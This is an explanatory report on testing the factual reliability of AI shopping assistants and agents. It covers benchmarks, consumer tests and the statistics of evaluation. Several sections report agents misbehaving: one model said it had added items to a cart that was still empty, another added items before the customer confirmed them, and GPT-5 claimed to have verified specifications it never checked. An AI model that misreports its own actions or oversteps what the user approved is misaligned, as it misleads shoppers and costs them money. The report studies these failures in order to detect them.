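Barry also found a false claim that only Consumer Reports could easily refute. Gemini's answer cited an article on the car site Autoblog for the claim that Consumer Reports had given the Lexus GX perfect reliability scores of 100. The real score was 46. The article was about used SUVs and drew on several sources, but Gemini's answer wrongly applied it to new cars. A checker who confirmed only that the cited page existed and mentioned Consumer Reports would have passed the claim. Asking the assistants to rely only on primary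 sources improved their answers. A shop can do the same by restricting its assistant to makers' pages and its own feed.

Older tests show that assistants can recommend poor products even when the facts on the page are correct. Morgan reports in *AI told us to buy these 8 products* that Which? asked the free version of ChatGPT for recommendations in 20 product categories, using three types of prompt. Its experts judged that fewer than half of the searches they analysed returned a good set of recommendations. The products recommended included a child car seat for which Which? had issued a safety alert, a phone that no longer had guaranteed security updates, and a cordless vacuum that did badly in the organisation's tests, where its filter let pollen and fine particles back into the room.

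A test against product pages would probably have passed that vacuum, because a page can correctly list a filter without showing how badly it works, which is what the shopper with the dust allergy needs to know. Specifications can't settle claims such as "good for allergies" or "reliable step tracking", so a seller should let its assistant make them only when a test supports them.

CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* reports a similar exercise in Australia in October 2024. ChatGPT praised the suction of a Samsung robot vacuum that had scored 25% for removing pet hair from carpet, and Meta AI recommended a bassinet that had failed CHOICE's safety test. The bassinet's maker, Stokke, later had an accredited laboratory retest the mattress, and the sample passed, but CHOICE stands by its result. A checker may therefore be unable to call an assistant's recommendation simply right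 or wrong, even when comparing it with a laboratory test, and should name the test alongside the verdict.

The broadest independent test covers advice rather than products. In November 2025 Which? scored six AI tools on 40 consumer questions about money, law, health and travel, and their overall scores ranged from 55% to 71%. One of Copilot's travel answers cited Which? but relied on other research instead of its advice. A retailer can't turn the Which? scores into an error rate for prices. The best published figure for price errors is still Product.ai's 15%, though the company sells a remedy for such errors.

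## Testing agents that search, choose and buy

If an assistant describes a vacuum cleaner's filter incorrectly, the shopper can check the claim. A shopping agent that makes the same mistake may put the wrong vacuum in the cart without mentioning the filter, so a tester who read only the agent's messages would miss the error.

An agent can also fail without getting any product fact wrong. It may order two vacuums instead of one, or compare models for so long that it never buys anything. It can also misreport its own actions, for example by saying it has added the pet edition to a cart that is still empty. Most published tests measure whether the agent made the right purchase. Only a few also check what the agent told the shopper, and the two results often differ.

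### How the tests differ

Testers can send agents to the live web or build a simulated store. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lets agents search the live web for real products. The agents find conflicting reviews and badly organised pages, as a shopper would, but the pages change, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

In a simulated store, the tester knows every price and feature and can give each agent the same task. Researchers at Alibaba built two such stores with products from the Asian marketplace Lazada. *ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses over 2.5 million products, and *Shopping Companion* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1.3 million. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026), from researchers at the marketplace Shopee, uses 3.7 million products from Amazon. The smallest store, described in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with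 Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026), has 10,000 products and the most detailed records.

| Test | Where the agent shops | Task | Correct answer | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tou and colleagues | Live web | Recommend all products that meet a set of conditions | A list that people verified | Overlap with the list |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated store | Find products, apply vouchers, keep to a budget | The products from which the task was written | Similarity in title, price and features |
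| Yu and colleagues | Simulated store | Find products that fit preferences from old chats | The shopper's preferences and budget | A model grader's yes or no |
| Du and colleagues | Simulated store | Recommend one product after finding out what the shopper needs | A target product, or another that meets every requirement | Exact match, or a model grader's approval |
| Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde | Simulated store | Fill a cart during a conversation | A hidden target cart | Exact match of products and quantities |

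Simulated stores usually have no expired prices, late deliveries or fraudulent sellers, so an agent that does well in one may still fail on the live web.

ShoppingBench is too old for a shop to learn much from it about current models, but it shows that an agent's success depends heavily on the task. GPT-4.1, the best of the 17 models tested, completed 48.2% of tasks overall. It completed 59.6% when it had to find a product from a description, but only 30.4% when it also had to use a voucher and stay within a budget. The benchmark scores the product chosen, not the agent's description of it, so an agent that chose the right product but described it wrongly would still succeed. In another group of tasks, the shopper identifies a product through a general fact that the agent has to know or look up, and GPT-4.1 completed 62.0% of these.

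The AI Consumer Index, which the AI training company Mercor published in December 2025, comes closer to testing factual claims. It checks whether the web pages a model retrieved support the relevant parts of the model's answer. The best model scored below 50% on the shopping tasks, and Mercor found that models tended to make up key details such as prices.

### What ShoppingComp's 17.76% means

ShoppingComp has 145 questions covering 558 scenarios, which are the separate needs within a request. For example, one shopper wants a gaming monitor that connects to a PlayStation and a MacBook, is readable in strong afternoon sun and fits on a desk 60 cm deep. Thirty-five product experts spent over 1,000 hours on the test. They and language models wrote the requirements for each question, and annotators checked those requirements. The team then collected candidate products and checked each against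 evidence such as the maker's specifications. For a question about a gaming mouse, only 3 of 34 candidates met every requirement.

| | Product match (F1) | Conditions met | Valid reasons | Safety questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.86% | 35.3% | 74.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.19% | 48.7% | 92.4% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.76% | 52.1% | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.82% | 57.1% | 88.0% | 28.3% |
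| ChatGPT's deep research | 22.47% | 59.3% | 83.1% | 37.9% |
| Human experts | 30.02% | 68.2% | 91.0% | 77.1% |

The headline scores of 17.76% for GPT-5.2 and 15.82% for Gemini 3 Pro measure how well an agent's recommendations match the verified list. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the agent's recommendations that are on the list, with recall, the share of the list that the agent found. Suppose the list contains four vacuums and an agent recommends eight, one of which is on it. Its precision is 12.5%, its recall is 25%, and its F1 is

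2 × 12.5% × 25% / (12.5% + 25%) = 16.7%

GPT-5.2's results were close to this, with 13.5% precision and 26.0% recall. The agent may have described the other seven vacuums accurately. One could be slightly too wide for the shopper's cupboard, and another could meet every condition but be missing from the list. An F1 of 17.76% therefore doesn't mean that 82% of the agent's statements were false, just as the human experts' F1 of about 30% doesn't mean that 70% of theirs were.

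The scores are also lower because Tou and colleagues removed questions that most of the tested agents got right and questions with more than ten suitable products.

The share of valid reasons is closer to a measure of factual accuracy. For each recommended product and each condition, a model grader judged whether the agent's explanation was factually correct and logical. GPT-5.2's explanations failed 8.3% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the experts' and 25.7% for GPT-4o's. These rates don't measure how often factual claims are wrong, because an explanation can fail through poor logic, and claims about features that the shopper didn't ask for don't count. The grader's judgements differed from people's in 5.5% of cases, which is large relative to GPT-5.2's 8.3% failure rate.

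The products GPT-5.2 recommended met only 52% of the conditions, yet 92% of its reasons were valid. This could happen if an agent recommended a product and correctly stated that it fails a condition. Grading errors may also explain part of the gap, because the grader agreed with people only 81% of the time on whether a product met a condition. When the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with DeepSeek V3.2 as the grader, GPT-5's score for conditions met fell from 48.7% to 36.6%. The ranking of the three models compared didn't change, so the test is better for comparing agents than for estimating how often one is right.

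Web search raised GPT-5.2's recall, the share of suitable products it found, from 16.0% to 26.0%, but raised its precision, the share of its picks that were suitable, only from 12.1% to 13.5%. ChatGPT's deep research feature, which reads many pages before it answers, matched the list of suitable products better, but 17% of the reasons it gave were invalid. A shop that gives its agent more pages to read should therefore check whether the agent's explanations get worse, even if its choices improve.

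The largest gap between agents and people was on safety. Forty-eight questions involve a danger that the shopper doesn't mention. In one, a shopper who usually cooks with stainless-steel pans wants a combined microwave and oven, so the answer has to warn against using metal in microwave mode. ChatGPT's deep research recommended a Panasonic model and noted how steadily the trays would sit, but didn't warn about metal. An answer can be entirely true and still fail these questions because it leaves something out, as with the missing ingredients in Smarter Sorting's test.

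The product lists also go out of date. The instructions limit agents to products released before September 2025, so anyone testing a newer model has to keep that limit or update the lists.

### Current agents in Visa's test

The card company Visa published a test of newer agents in November 2026. In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), 22 agents tried to buy a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance for a simulated shopper. The shopper, also an AI agent, had a list of needs, such as a 30-day return window and a TV that worked with a child's games console. It volunteered only some of them, so the buying agent had to ask about the rest.

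The overall success rate was about 57%. A Gemini agent and a Meta agent tied for first at 82%, a Claude agent came third at 76%, and an OpenAI agent came sixth at 64%. The five agents that were most expensive to run averaged 67%, and the five cheapest averaged 50%.

Roberts reports 15 shopping trips per agent, but no whole number of successes out of 15 comes to 82%, 76% or 64%. All three figures fit 45 trips per agent, which would be 15 for each product. If that's right, the leaders succeeded on 37 trips and Claude on 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

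Visa's score counts a trip as a failure whether the agent never suggests a suitable TV, which wastes some of the shopper's time, or buys the wrong one, which leads to a return. In the earlier example, where an agent gains $1 from a correct purchase and loses $40 on a bad one, the break-even error rate was 2.4%. If the leading agents made even one wrong purchase alongside their 37 correct ones, their error rate would be 2.6%. They would therefore be worth using without review only if nearly all of their failed trips ended without a purchase.

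Visa builds payment tools for agents and gains if people trust agents, so the low scores it reported are more believable than high ones would have been. But the success rate doesn't separate wrong purchases caused by a factual error from those caused by the agent's failure to ask a question.

### Checking claims against the store's records

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde designed their store to separate such causes. Before each conversation, their software chooses a hidden target cart and decides when the customer will mention each item. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then plays the customer. The store logs every search and every change to the cart, so a program can later reconstruct what the cart contained at any point.

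To check what the agent told the customer, a language model splits the agent's messages into separate claims and sorts them by type. If the agent said it had added a hat to the cart, a program looks for that action in the log. If it quoted a price, a stock level or a total, a program compares the number with the catalogue and the reconstructed cart. A model grader judges only claims about a product's attributes, such as its material or texture, because checking them requires understanding language. For example, the grader must decide whether "good for cold mornings" follows from "merino wool".

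The hallucination score is 1 minus the share of checkable claims that were false or unsupported, so higher is better. Exact-cart success is the share of 100 shopping trials in which the final cart contained exactly the right products in the right quantities. The last three columns of the table give the average share of claims of each type that were false or unsupported. All eight agents run on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

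| Agent | Exact-cart success | Hallucination score | Actions | Numbers | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.57 | 0.96 | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 | 0.89 | 6.0% | 3.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.53 | 0.95 | 5.0% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 0.97 | 7.6% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.49 | 0.97 | 5.5% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.45 | 0.95 | 8.1% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
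| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.41 | 0.97 | 8.4% | 1.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.30 | 0.86 | 15.8% | 2.9% | 25.2% |

An agent can be truthful and still bad at shopping. Qwen3.5 27B had one of the highest hallucination scores but filled only 41% of carts correctly. GPT-OSS filled 54% correctly, although nearly a quarter of its attribute claims failed the check. A shop that looked only at carts might choose GPT-OSS and find out about its product descriptions from customers. (With 100 trials each, small differences in cart success mean little. The data clearly separate only the best agent from the two worst.)

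In one conversation, a customer asked GPT-OSS for black licorice, and it recommended a product it called "slightly crunchy", although the catalogue described it as chewy. The customer chose a different licorice and the final cart was perfect, so a test that examined only the cart would have recorded a complete success.

When a customer asked Qwen3 30B to add a cap and a beanie, the agent replied that it had added both. The log contains no such action before that message, and the customer then complained that the cart hadn't changed. Across its conversations, about one in six of Qwen3 30B's claims about its own actions had no matching entry in the log. A shop can prevent this error more easily than an invented texture, because its software can display the real cart instead of the agent's account of it.

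Most failed carts weren't wrong orders. Depending on the agent, between 27% and 63% of trials ended because the agent ran out of turns. Other agents bought too much. In one conversation, Qwen3.5 35B found all 15 products on a list but ended with 28 different products in the cart, including nine units of an item the customer wanted once. An agent like that would cause a lot of returns even if it made no false claims.

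All eight agents made fewer errors with numbers than with attributes. They can copy a price directly from a search result, but they write descriptions in their own words, which gives them more chances to add something. Error rates for numbers were low, at 1.1% to 4.5%, but prices in the simulated store never change. The test therefore measures how well an agent copies a current price, not how accurately it quotes prices on the live web. In Product.ai's test, which also covered prices that had expired or belonged to another variant, 15% of verifiable prices were wrong.

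The attribute rates depend more on the grader. When GPT-5.4 rescored conversations from two of the agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.90 to 0.85. Nobody has compared either grader with human judgements. A difference between 0.95 and 0.97 is therefore too small to matter. The fourfold gap in attribute errors between the two worst agents and the others is much harder to explain by grading.

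The simulated customer also made the task easier than a real one would, because it sometimes gave the exact product name after a failed search. In the shopping trials it asked only for products that the store had in stock, so those trials can't show whether an agent invents a product when none fits. In ten separate trials per agent, the customer asked for products that the store didn't have. When a search came back empty, the agents reported this honestly at least 88% of the time, although there were very few such cases. Larger commercial models would probably do better overall than these eight, which have 20 to 35 billion parameters.

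### Where agents invent

Yu and colleagues studied where purchases go wrong. Their agents had to find a shopper's preferences in old conversations, then recommend either one product or a bundle that qualified for a voucher. GPT-5 succeeded on 75% of the single-product tasks and 54% of the bundle tasks. In a separate analysis of 200 GPT-5 runs, a language model classified the 69 failures by main cause.

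| Main cause | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stated product features it hadn't verified | 27 | 39.1% |
| It combined products from different shops, so the voucher didn't apply | 11 | 15.9% |
| It recommended several products when the task required one | 9 | 13.0% |
| It made up or misattributed specifications or prices | 8 | 11.6% |
| It assumed preferences without checking the full conversation | 7 | 10.1% |
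| It skipped necessary searches | 7 | 10.1% |

The largest group is unsupported claims, some of which may be true. In one run, a shopper with a toddler and a cat wanted something to keep lizards away. GPT-5 recommended a device it described as ultrasonic and completely safe for people and pets. The product record listed only that the device had lights, was portable and was eco-friendly. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent inferred the other features from the product's title. The device may have been ultrasonic, but sellers often fill titles with search terms, so a title is poor evidence that something is safe for a toddler.

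GPT-5 had opened the record in that run before it made the claim, so requiring an agent to look up each product is not enough. The shop also has to check that every feature the agent states appears in the record, and have the agent leave out any that don't.

In another run, GPT-5 told the shopper it had verified that a solar inverter was a 3-kilowatt, 24-volt model, but the record gave neither value. In the most extreme failure, the agent recommended a bundle of a breast pump and a washing machine cleaner without searching for either product. It used placeholder product codes and calculated the voucher discount from prices it hadn't looked up. A shop can block this kind of error by rejecting any product code that isn't in its catalogue.

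Unverified claims account for 27 of GPT-5's 69 failed runs (39.1%), or 13.5% of all 200 runs. The share of all runs with unverified claims may be higher, because the team analysed only the failures, and successful runs may contain such claims too, as the licorice conversation did. At least 20 of the 69 failures came from ignoring the rules on shops or the number of products, which better product data wouldn't prevent.

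Yu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to search more carefully. Training it with examples and rewards for good final answers raised its success rate from 25.0% to 59.5%. Adding rewards for useful searches raised the rate to 63.5%, a gain of only eight tasks out of the 200 tested. The final rate is close to GPT-5's 64.5%, which suggests that many failures come from behaviour that training can change. However, the comparison favours the small model because it was trained on 800 tasks of the same kind.

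Agents may also check less when checking carries a penalty. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on an experiment in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight language models in a simulated shop. The models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when they received a vague instruction and faced an artificial penalty for inspecting product details. Real agents face a similar constraint because each page they open takes time and computing power. A developer who limits the number of pages to save money may therefore get an agent that guesses more, and a test without that limit wouldn't reveal it.

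### Checking the grader in both directions

Several of these results depend on a model grader, which can reject a suitable product or accept an unsuitable one. EComAgentBench shows how a tester can check for both mistakes.

Each of its 662 tasks has one target product and about ten requirements. The shopper mentions some in the request, while others are in a saved profile or come out only if the agent asks the right question. The agent has up to 100 steps to recommend one product. It succeeds if it recommends the target, or if the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finds that another product meets every requirement.

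Among seven models, the success rate ranged from 19.5% for Qwen3 30B to 57.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 came second with 47.0%, although it met more of the individual requirements than Opus (81.0% against 76.6%). If GPT-5.4 had had an independent 81% chance of meeting each requirement, it would have met all ten on only 12% of tasks, so its failures must have clustered in some tasks, as errors about companies did in Searchable's audits. The agents had particular trouble with requirements that the shopper hadn't stated. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the request but only 69.8% of those in the profile, even though almost every model read the profile.

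Du and colleagues checked whether the grader wrongly rejected correct answers by looking at the runs in which an agent recommended the target. These answers are correct by definition, so any requirement the grader marked as failed was a grading mistake. Such mistakes occurred in 4 of 1,755 runs, and at most once per model.

The grader approved a product other than the target in 83 runs, 17 of them from GPT-5.4. To look for wrong acceptances, the team rechecked all 161 requirements in those 17 runs against the catalogue and reviews, and found no product that the grader should have rejected. In four cases, the catalogue itself was wrong or misleading. For example, it listed the form of a large Canon camera as "compact".

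Seventeen runs without a mistake are weak evidence on their own, since up to 16% of the grader's approvals could still be wrong. The stronger argument is that these approvals rarely mattered. Even if all 83 had been wrong, the average success rate across the 4,634 runs would have fallen by only 1.8 percentage points. A shop can likewise rely less on a grader by writing tasks that usually have one correct product.

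If an agent recommended a suitable product other than the target and the grader wrongly rejected it, the run counted as the agent's failure, and neither check would have caught the mistake. The grader also judged only the products, so an agent that recommended the target but invented three of its features would have passed.

The hardest requirements to meet concerned customer opinions, such as reviewers finding a phone charger's angle easy to adjust. Models satisfied between 33.7% and 67.4% of these. The team examined 104 failures in which an agent had retrieved some reviews of the product it recommended. Those reviews supported the required opinion in only 28 cases. In the other 76, the agent had recommended the product without evidence that it met the requirement. A shop that lets its agent summarise "what customers think" should check that the agent has found reviews that support the summary.

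### Deceived agents

In all these tests, the tester assumes that the product pages are honest. Manic (2026) drops that assumption in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*. Nine AI models went Christmas shopping a total of 6,156 times and bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it.

If the models made equal numbers of shopping trips, each made 684, and the eight that bought the fake deal did so on about 42% of theirs. Zero purchases in 684 trips would be strong evidence that Opus avoids that particular deal, but much weaker evidence that it would avoid a more convincing fake. The result would also mean less if Opus had turned down genuine discounts as well, because an agent that refused every large discount would avoid fake deals but be useless for shopping in a sale.

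An agent can buy a fake deal without hallucinating. Suppose a fraudulent page offers the $329 pet edition for $49, and the agent tells the shopper that the page lists it for $49. That statement is accurate, but the agent has failed to detect that the offer is fake, and it may never address whether it is genuine. An agent can also fail in both ways, by missing the fraud and falsely telling the shopper that the seller is the official shop. If that claim appeared on the page, though, the agent copied it rather than invented it.

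A tester can distinguish the agent's own errors from deception by comparing the agent's statement with the page, and then the page with the verified record. The agent introduced the error if its statement differs from the page, and was deceived if its statement matches a page that is false. An agent that follows its sources more closely may be easier to deceive.

The share of real purchases that would go to fraudsters depends on how often agents come across fake deals, so the 37% alone can't establish it. If an agent met a fake deal on 1% of its trips and bought it 37% of the time, 0.37% of its trips would end in a fraudulent purchase. A fraudulent shop keeps the whole payment and may also steal the card details. If the average loss were $300 and a correct purchase were still worth $1, the agent would break even at an error rate of 0.33%, so fraud alone would cause a net loss, even without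 any other mistakes.

Fake shops are also getting easier to make. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports that chatbots are steering people towards shops that scammers created with AI. Landymore reports that in Podqi's test of shopping recommendations, ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its answers that showed a risky site, the highest share of the three assistants. Such a warning helps a shopper who reads it before paying, but an agent that buys without review needs a rule that stops purchases from risky sites.

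The most reliable rule is probably to let the agent buy only from approved sellers, which a shop's own agent does automatically. If a general agent that searches the whole web used a fixed list, it would exclude many small, honest shops. It could instead ask the shopper to approve any purchase from an unfamiliar seller or at a price far below the usual one, and the $49 vacuum would meet both conditions.

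## Designing a reliability test for a shopping agent

No published test covers a retailer's own products, prices and refund terms, so the retailer has to test its agent itself. For example, an online shop that sells vacuum cleaners, ovens, fridges and heaters might have an agent that answers questions and fills carts. The shop has to decide whether to release the agent and whether to let it place orders.

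The shop should first write down the claim it hopes to make, such as "fewer than 1% of the facts our agent states to customers are false". It should also define "false" before testing, because otherwise it can improve its result just by deciding that unsupported claims don't count. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they develop or run a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published this guidance, which comes from public bodies in nine countries and the EU.

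### Choosing the questions

Most of the test questions should come from what customers have typed into the shop's search box, chats and support emails. The shop removes personal details, groups the questions by product category and by how much harm a wrong answer could do, and draws at random from each group in proportion to its traffic. It keeps spelling mistakes and vague wording, because customers will keep writing that way.

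A shop without such records can have a language model write questions. *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, by the testing company Resaro, describes a test in which the search assistant on Singapore Airlines' website was asked 2,800 questions. A model wrote about two-thirds of them, and Resaro made the rest by altering questions from the airline's internal tests with synonyms and misspellings. A model can cover many topics quickly, but it probably writes tidier questions than travellers do.

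In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks. They gave each task in five paraphrases and, in separate runs, made the agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time. Most models coped well with the tool failures, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. The shop should therefore test its agent with both "does it have a HEPA filter?" and "is it OK for a dust allergy?"

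A random sample contains few of the questions that agents find hardest, so the shop needs a second set that it writes on purpose.

| Kind of question | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Rare product | Which dustbag fits this discontinued vacuum? | The type given in the maker's manual |
| False premise | How do I wash the standard edition's HEPA filter? | It doesn't have one |
| No published answer | How loud is the pet edition? | The maker gives no noise level |
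| No suitable product | Which heater under $30 can I use in a bathroom? | The shop sells none |
| Outside the shop's business | Can I deduct a new fridge from my taxes? | The agent can't advise on that |

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, also recommends testing whether an application invents answers on topics it wasn't built for.

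The shop should report the two sets separately, because an average over both depends on how many hard questions it wrote. Suppose it checks 400 claims each about popular products, rare products and safety, and finds 2, 16 and 8 errors. The plain average error rate is 2.2%. If these groups make up 85%, 13% and 2% of traffic, about 1.0% of the claims customers see would be wrong.

For shopping tasks, it is safer to choose the answer before writing the request. Du and colleagues fixed each target product and its requirements in code, then had a language model put them into words, so the model couldn't change what counted as correct. They also checked that the opening request didn't state word for word any requirement the agent was supposed to discover. Of 921 candidate tasks, 662 passed all the checks, and a shop building its own test should expect to discard a similar share.

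If developers adjust the agent's instructions until it passes a particular set of questions, its score on that set no longer predicts how it will do with customers. A sign of this is a higher error rate on new questions than on old ones, for example 16 errors in 1,000 claims (1.6%) on a fresh set, compared with 12 in 3,000 (0.4%) on the set everyone has worked with. The shop can prevent this by giving developers one set to practise on and keeping another sealed until the release decision. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the US standards institute now tests models on data it keeps hidden from developers for the same reason.

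### Recording the correct answers

Each time the agent answers, the shop's software should save both the record the agent received and the one in the live sales system. If the agent quoted $249 and its record showed $249, but the live system showed $269, the feed was late and a better model wouldn't have helped.

A record may be outdated if the error rate rises with the time between the answer and the check, or if several prices marked wrong all match the current product page.

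Answer keys contain plain mistakes too. Rabanser and colleagues used tasks from τ-bench, a well-known test in which agents handle customer service requests. An earlier review had found errors, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so they kept only the other 26. The agents were much more accurate on those. Hundreds of research teams can use a test for a long time before anyone checks it this closely, and a shop's first answer key is unlikely to be better.

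τ-bench ran each of its retail tasks more than 40 times and examined all those on which the agent rarely or never succeeded. A task that no agent can complete often has a wrong answer key. This check is useful, but it won't find a key that accepts a wrong answer, so the shop should also have someone recheck a random sample of the passes.

### Splitting and labelling the answers

Suppose a customer asks about the $329 pet edition of a vacuum, which cost $299 until Sunday. The agent gives the old price and says the vacuum has a HEPA filter, is quiet enough for a small flat and comes with 90-day returns, though the shop's policy allows only 30 days. It also says it doesn't know whether older dustbags fit.

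| Part of the answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It costs $299 | Stale | True until Sunday |
| It has a HEPA filter | True | The SKU's record lists one |
| It is quiet enough for a small flat | Unsupported | No record gives a noise level |
| Returns are free for 90 days | False | The policy allows 30 days |
| The agent doesn't know about older dustbags | Abstained | It made no claim |

Stale claims count as errors, but labeling them separately shows how many errors faster updates would prevent. The shop can ask the maker about unsupported claims. If some remain unresolved, it should report the error rate twice, once counting them as true and once as false. If one rate is within the limit and the other exceeds it, the test is inconclusive.

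Resaro's method checks an agent's answer for unsupported claims and omissions. One language model splits the agent's answer and the correct answer into separate claims. Another checks whether the correct answer supports each of the agent's claims, and then whether the agent's answer includes each claim in the correct one. For a heater, the shop would include the warning "do not cover" in the correct answer, so that an answer without it fails.

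Resaro also tested the parts of the system separately. If the assistant retrieved the wrong document, the search needs work, but if it retrieved the right one and then added something that wasn't in it, the problem is in how it writes answers. A shop that has only a single overall score can't tell which part failed and may spend months improving the wrong one.

An agent's actions also need labels, and their order matters. In the simulated store that Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde built, one agent, GPT-OSS, made 15.3% of its cart additions before the customer had confirmed them. If the customer then accepted the item, a check of the final cart would miss the early addition. A timestamped log of every message and action would reveal it.

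### The two-phase check

Having a person or a large model check every claim against every record is expensive. Jiang and colleagues faced this problem with Amazon's product listings and split the checking into two phases. First, simple software looks for each generated value in the seller's original listing. If it can't find a value, a language model then looks for supporting evidence and decides whether the value is supported.

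The first phase saved most of the cost because, with exact word matching, it sent only 7.4% of values in structured fields, such as colour or size, and 12.5% of free-text values to the language model. On free text, the detector's precision (the share of its alarms that were right) was less than a quarter of Amazon's target, and the language model barely improved it. For example, the detector flagged the listing model's recommendation of a sandal for walking, which the human checkers thought was common sense.

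Amazon didn't publish the targets, so we don't know the actual detection rates. The second phase used Claude 2, and a current model would surely handle the sandal better. The division of work is still sensible, and our appliance shop can have software compare prices, weights and product codes with the record, leaving descriptions to the language model and the shop's staff.

The second phase checks only the claims that the first phase flags, so it can't catch errors the first phase misses. If the first phase catches 95% of errors and the second confirms 90% of those, the two together catch only 85.5%. Word matching also misses claims that describe the wrong variant. For example, "HEPA filter" appears on the standard edition's page in the column that compares it with the pet edition, so the software would pass a false claim that the standard edition has one. The shop should match each claim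 against the record for that SKU instead of the whole page. To measure what the first phase misses, the shop can plant known errors, such as swapped filters, and count how many pass.

### Weighing the errors

Suppose staff check all 3,000 claims in the main sample and find that 24 are false. Fourteen are minor, such as a wrong colour name. Eight would lead to a return, and two are claims that a heater is safe to use where it isn't.

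Rabanser and colleagues weight violations of an agent's rules at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity. On that scale, the shop's errors add up to 14 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 9.5, and the two heater errors make up about a fifth of the total, which seems far too little. If the shop instead weights each error by its estimated loss, using $2, $40 and $5,000 for the three severity levels, the total is $10,348, and the heater errors account for 97% of it.

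Money is a better scale for a shop because it fits the earlier break-even formula, but the result depends heavily on the $5,000, which is a guess. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Because an average would hide those few, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate requirement.

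The overall error rate can also be much lower than the rate in a dangerous category. If the two heater errors came from only 100 claims about heater safety, the error rate there was 2%, compared with 0.8% overall. The shop should report the number of claims and errors in each category. A category with no errors in only 12 claims has not passed, because 12 claims are too few to show that its error rate is low.

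### How many checks a claim of reliability needs

If a share p of an agent's claims is false and the errors are independent, the chance of finding no false claims in n checks is (1 − p)^n. To support "below 1%" at 95% confidence, the shop needs enough error-free checks that an agent with a 1% error rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time. That takes 299 checks, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. The table gives the number of checks needed for several limits, including the invented ones from the earlier section on acceptable error rates.

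| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed if none finds an error |
|---|---|
| 2.4% (product questions) | 124 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.25% (prices and policies) | 1,197 |
| 0.12% (buying without review) | 2,495 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing three by the error limit gives the approximate sample size. Each kind of claim that needs its own limit also needs its own sample, because 2,995 correct answers about vacuum weights are no evidence about heater safety.

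Good agents can also fail a test that allows no errors. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would get through 299 checks without an error only 22% of the time. If the shop decides in advance to allow one error, it needs 473 checks. Larger samples make it easier to tell a good agent from a bad one.

When there are errors, the shop needs an interval around the measured rate. The usual method adds and subtracts about two standard errors, but this works badly for rare events. With no errors in 299 checks, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the agent were perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The Wilson interval is a better choice:

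(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the measured error rate, n is the number of checks, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 24 errors in 3,000 claims, r is 0.8% and the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.2%. The measured rate is below 1%, but the shop hasn't shown that the true rate is. With 19 errors, the upper end would have been just under 1%. (The 299 rule puts the whole 5% risk on one side, while this interval divides it between both. A one-sided limit for the 24 errors would be about 1.1%, which is still too high.)

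### Why claims about one product count for less

These calculations treat the 3,000 claims as independent, but errors about the same product tend to cluster (see the section on acceptable error rates).

If every product contributes m claims, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same product, the 3,000 claims are worth about

3,000 / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 0, errors on the same product are unrelated. When it is 1, all claims about a product are right or wrong together, and each product counts once. With 300 products, ten claims each and a ρ of 0.3, the sample is worth about 810 independent claims. The interval for a measured rate of 0.8% then widens to between roughly 0.4% and 1.7%.

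The effect can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends publishing the number of groups beside the number of questions. A shop that reads "3,000 checks" in a vendor's brochure should ask how many products they covered.

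Repeating each question reduces the randomness in the answers, but not the risk that the shop picked an unusual set of questions. In one of Miller's examples, asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. With a fixed budget, the shop learns more about its error rate by asking about new products than by repeating questions.

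### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

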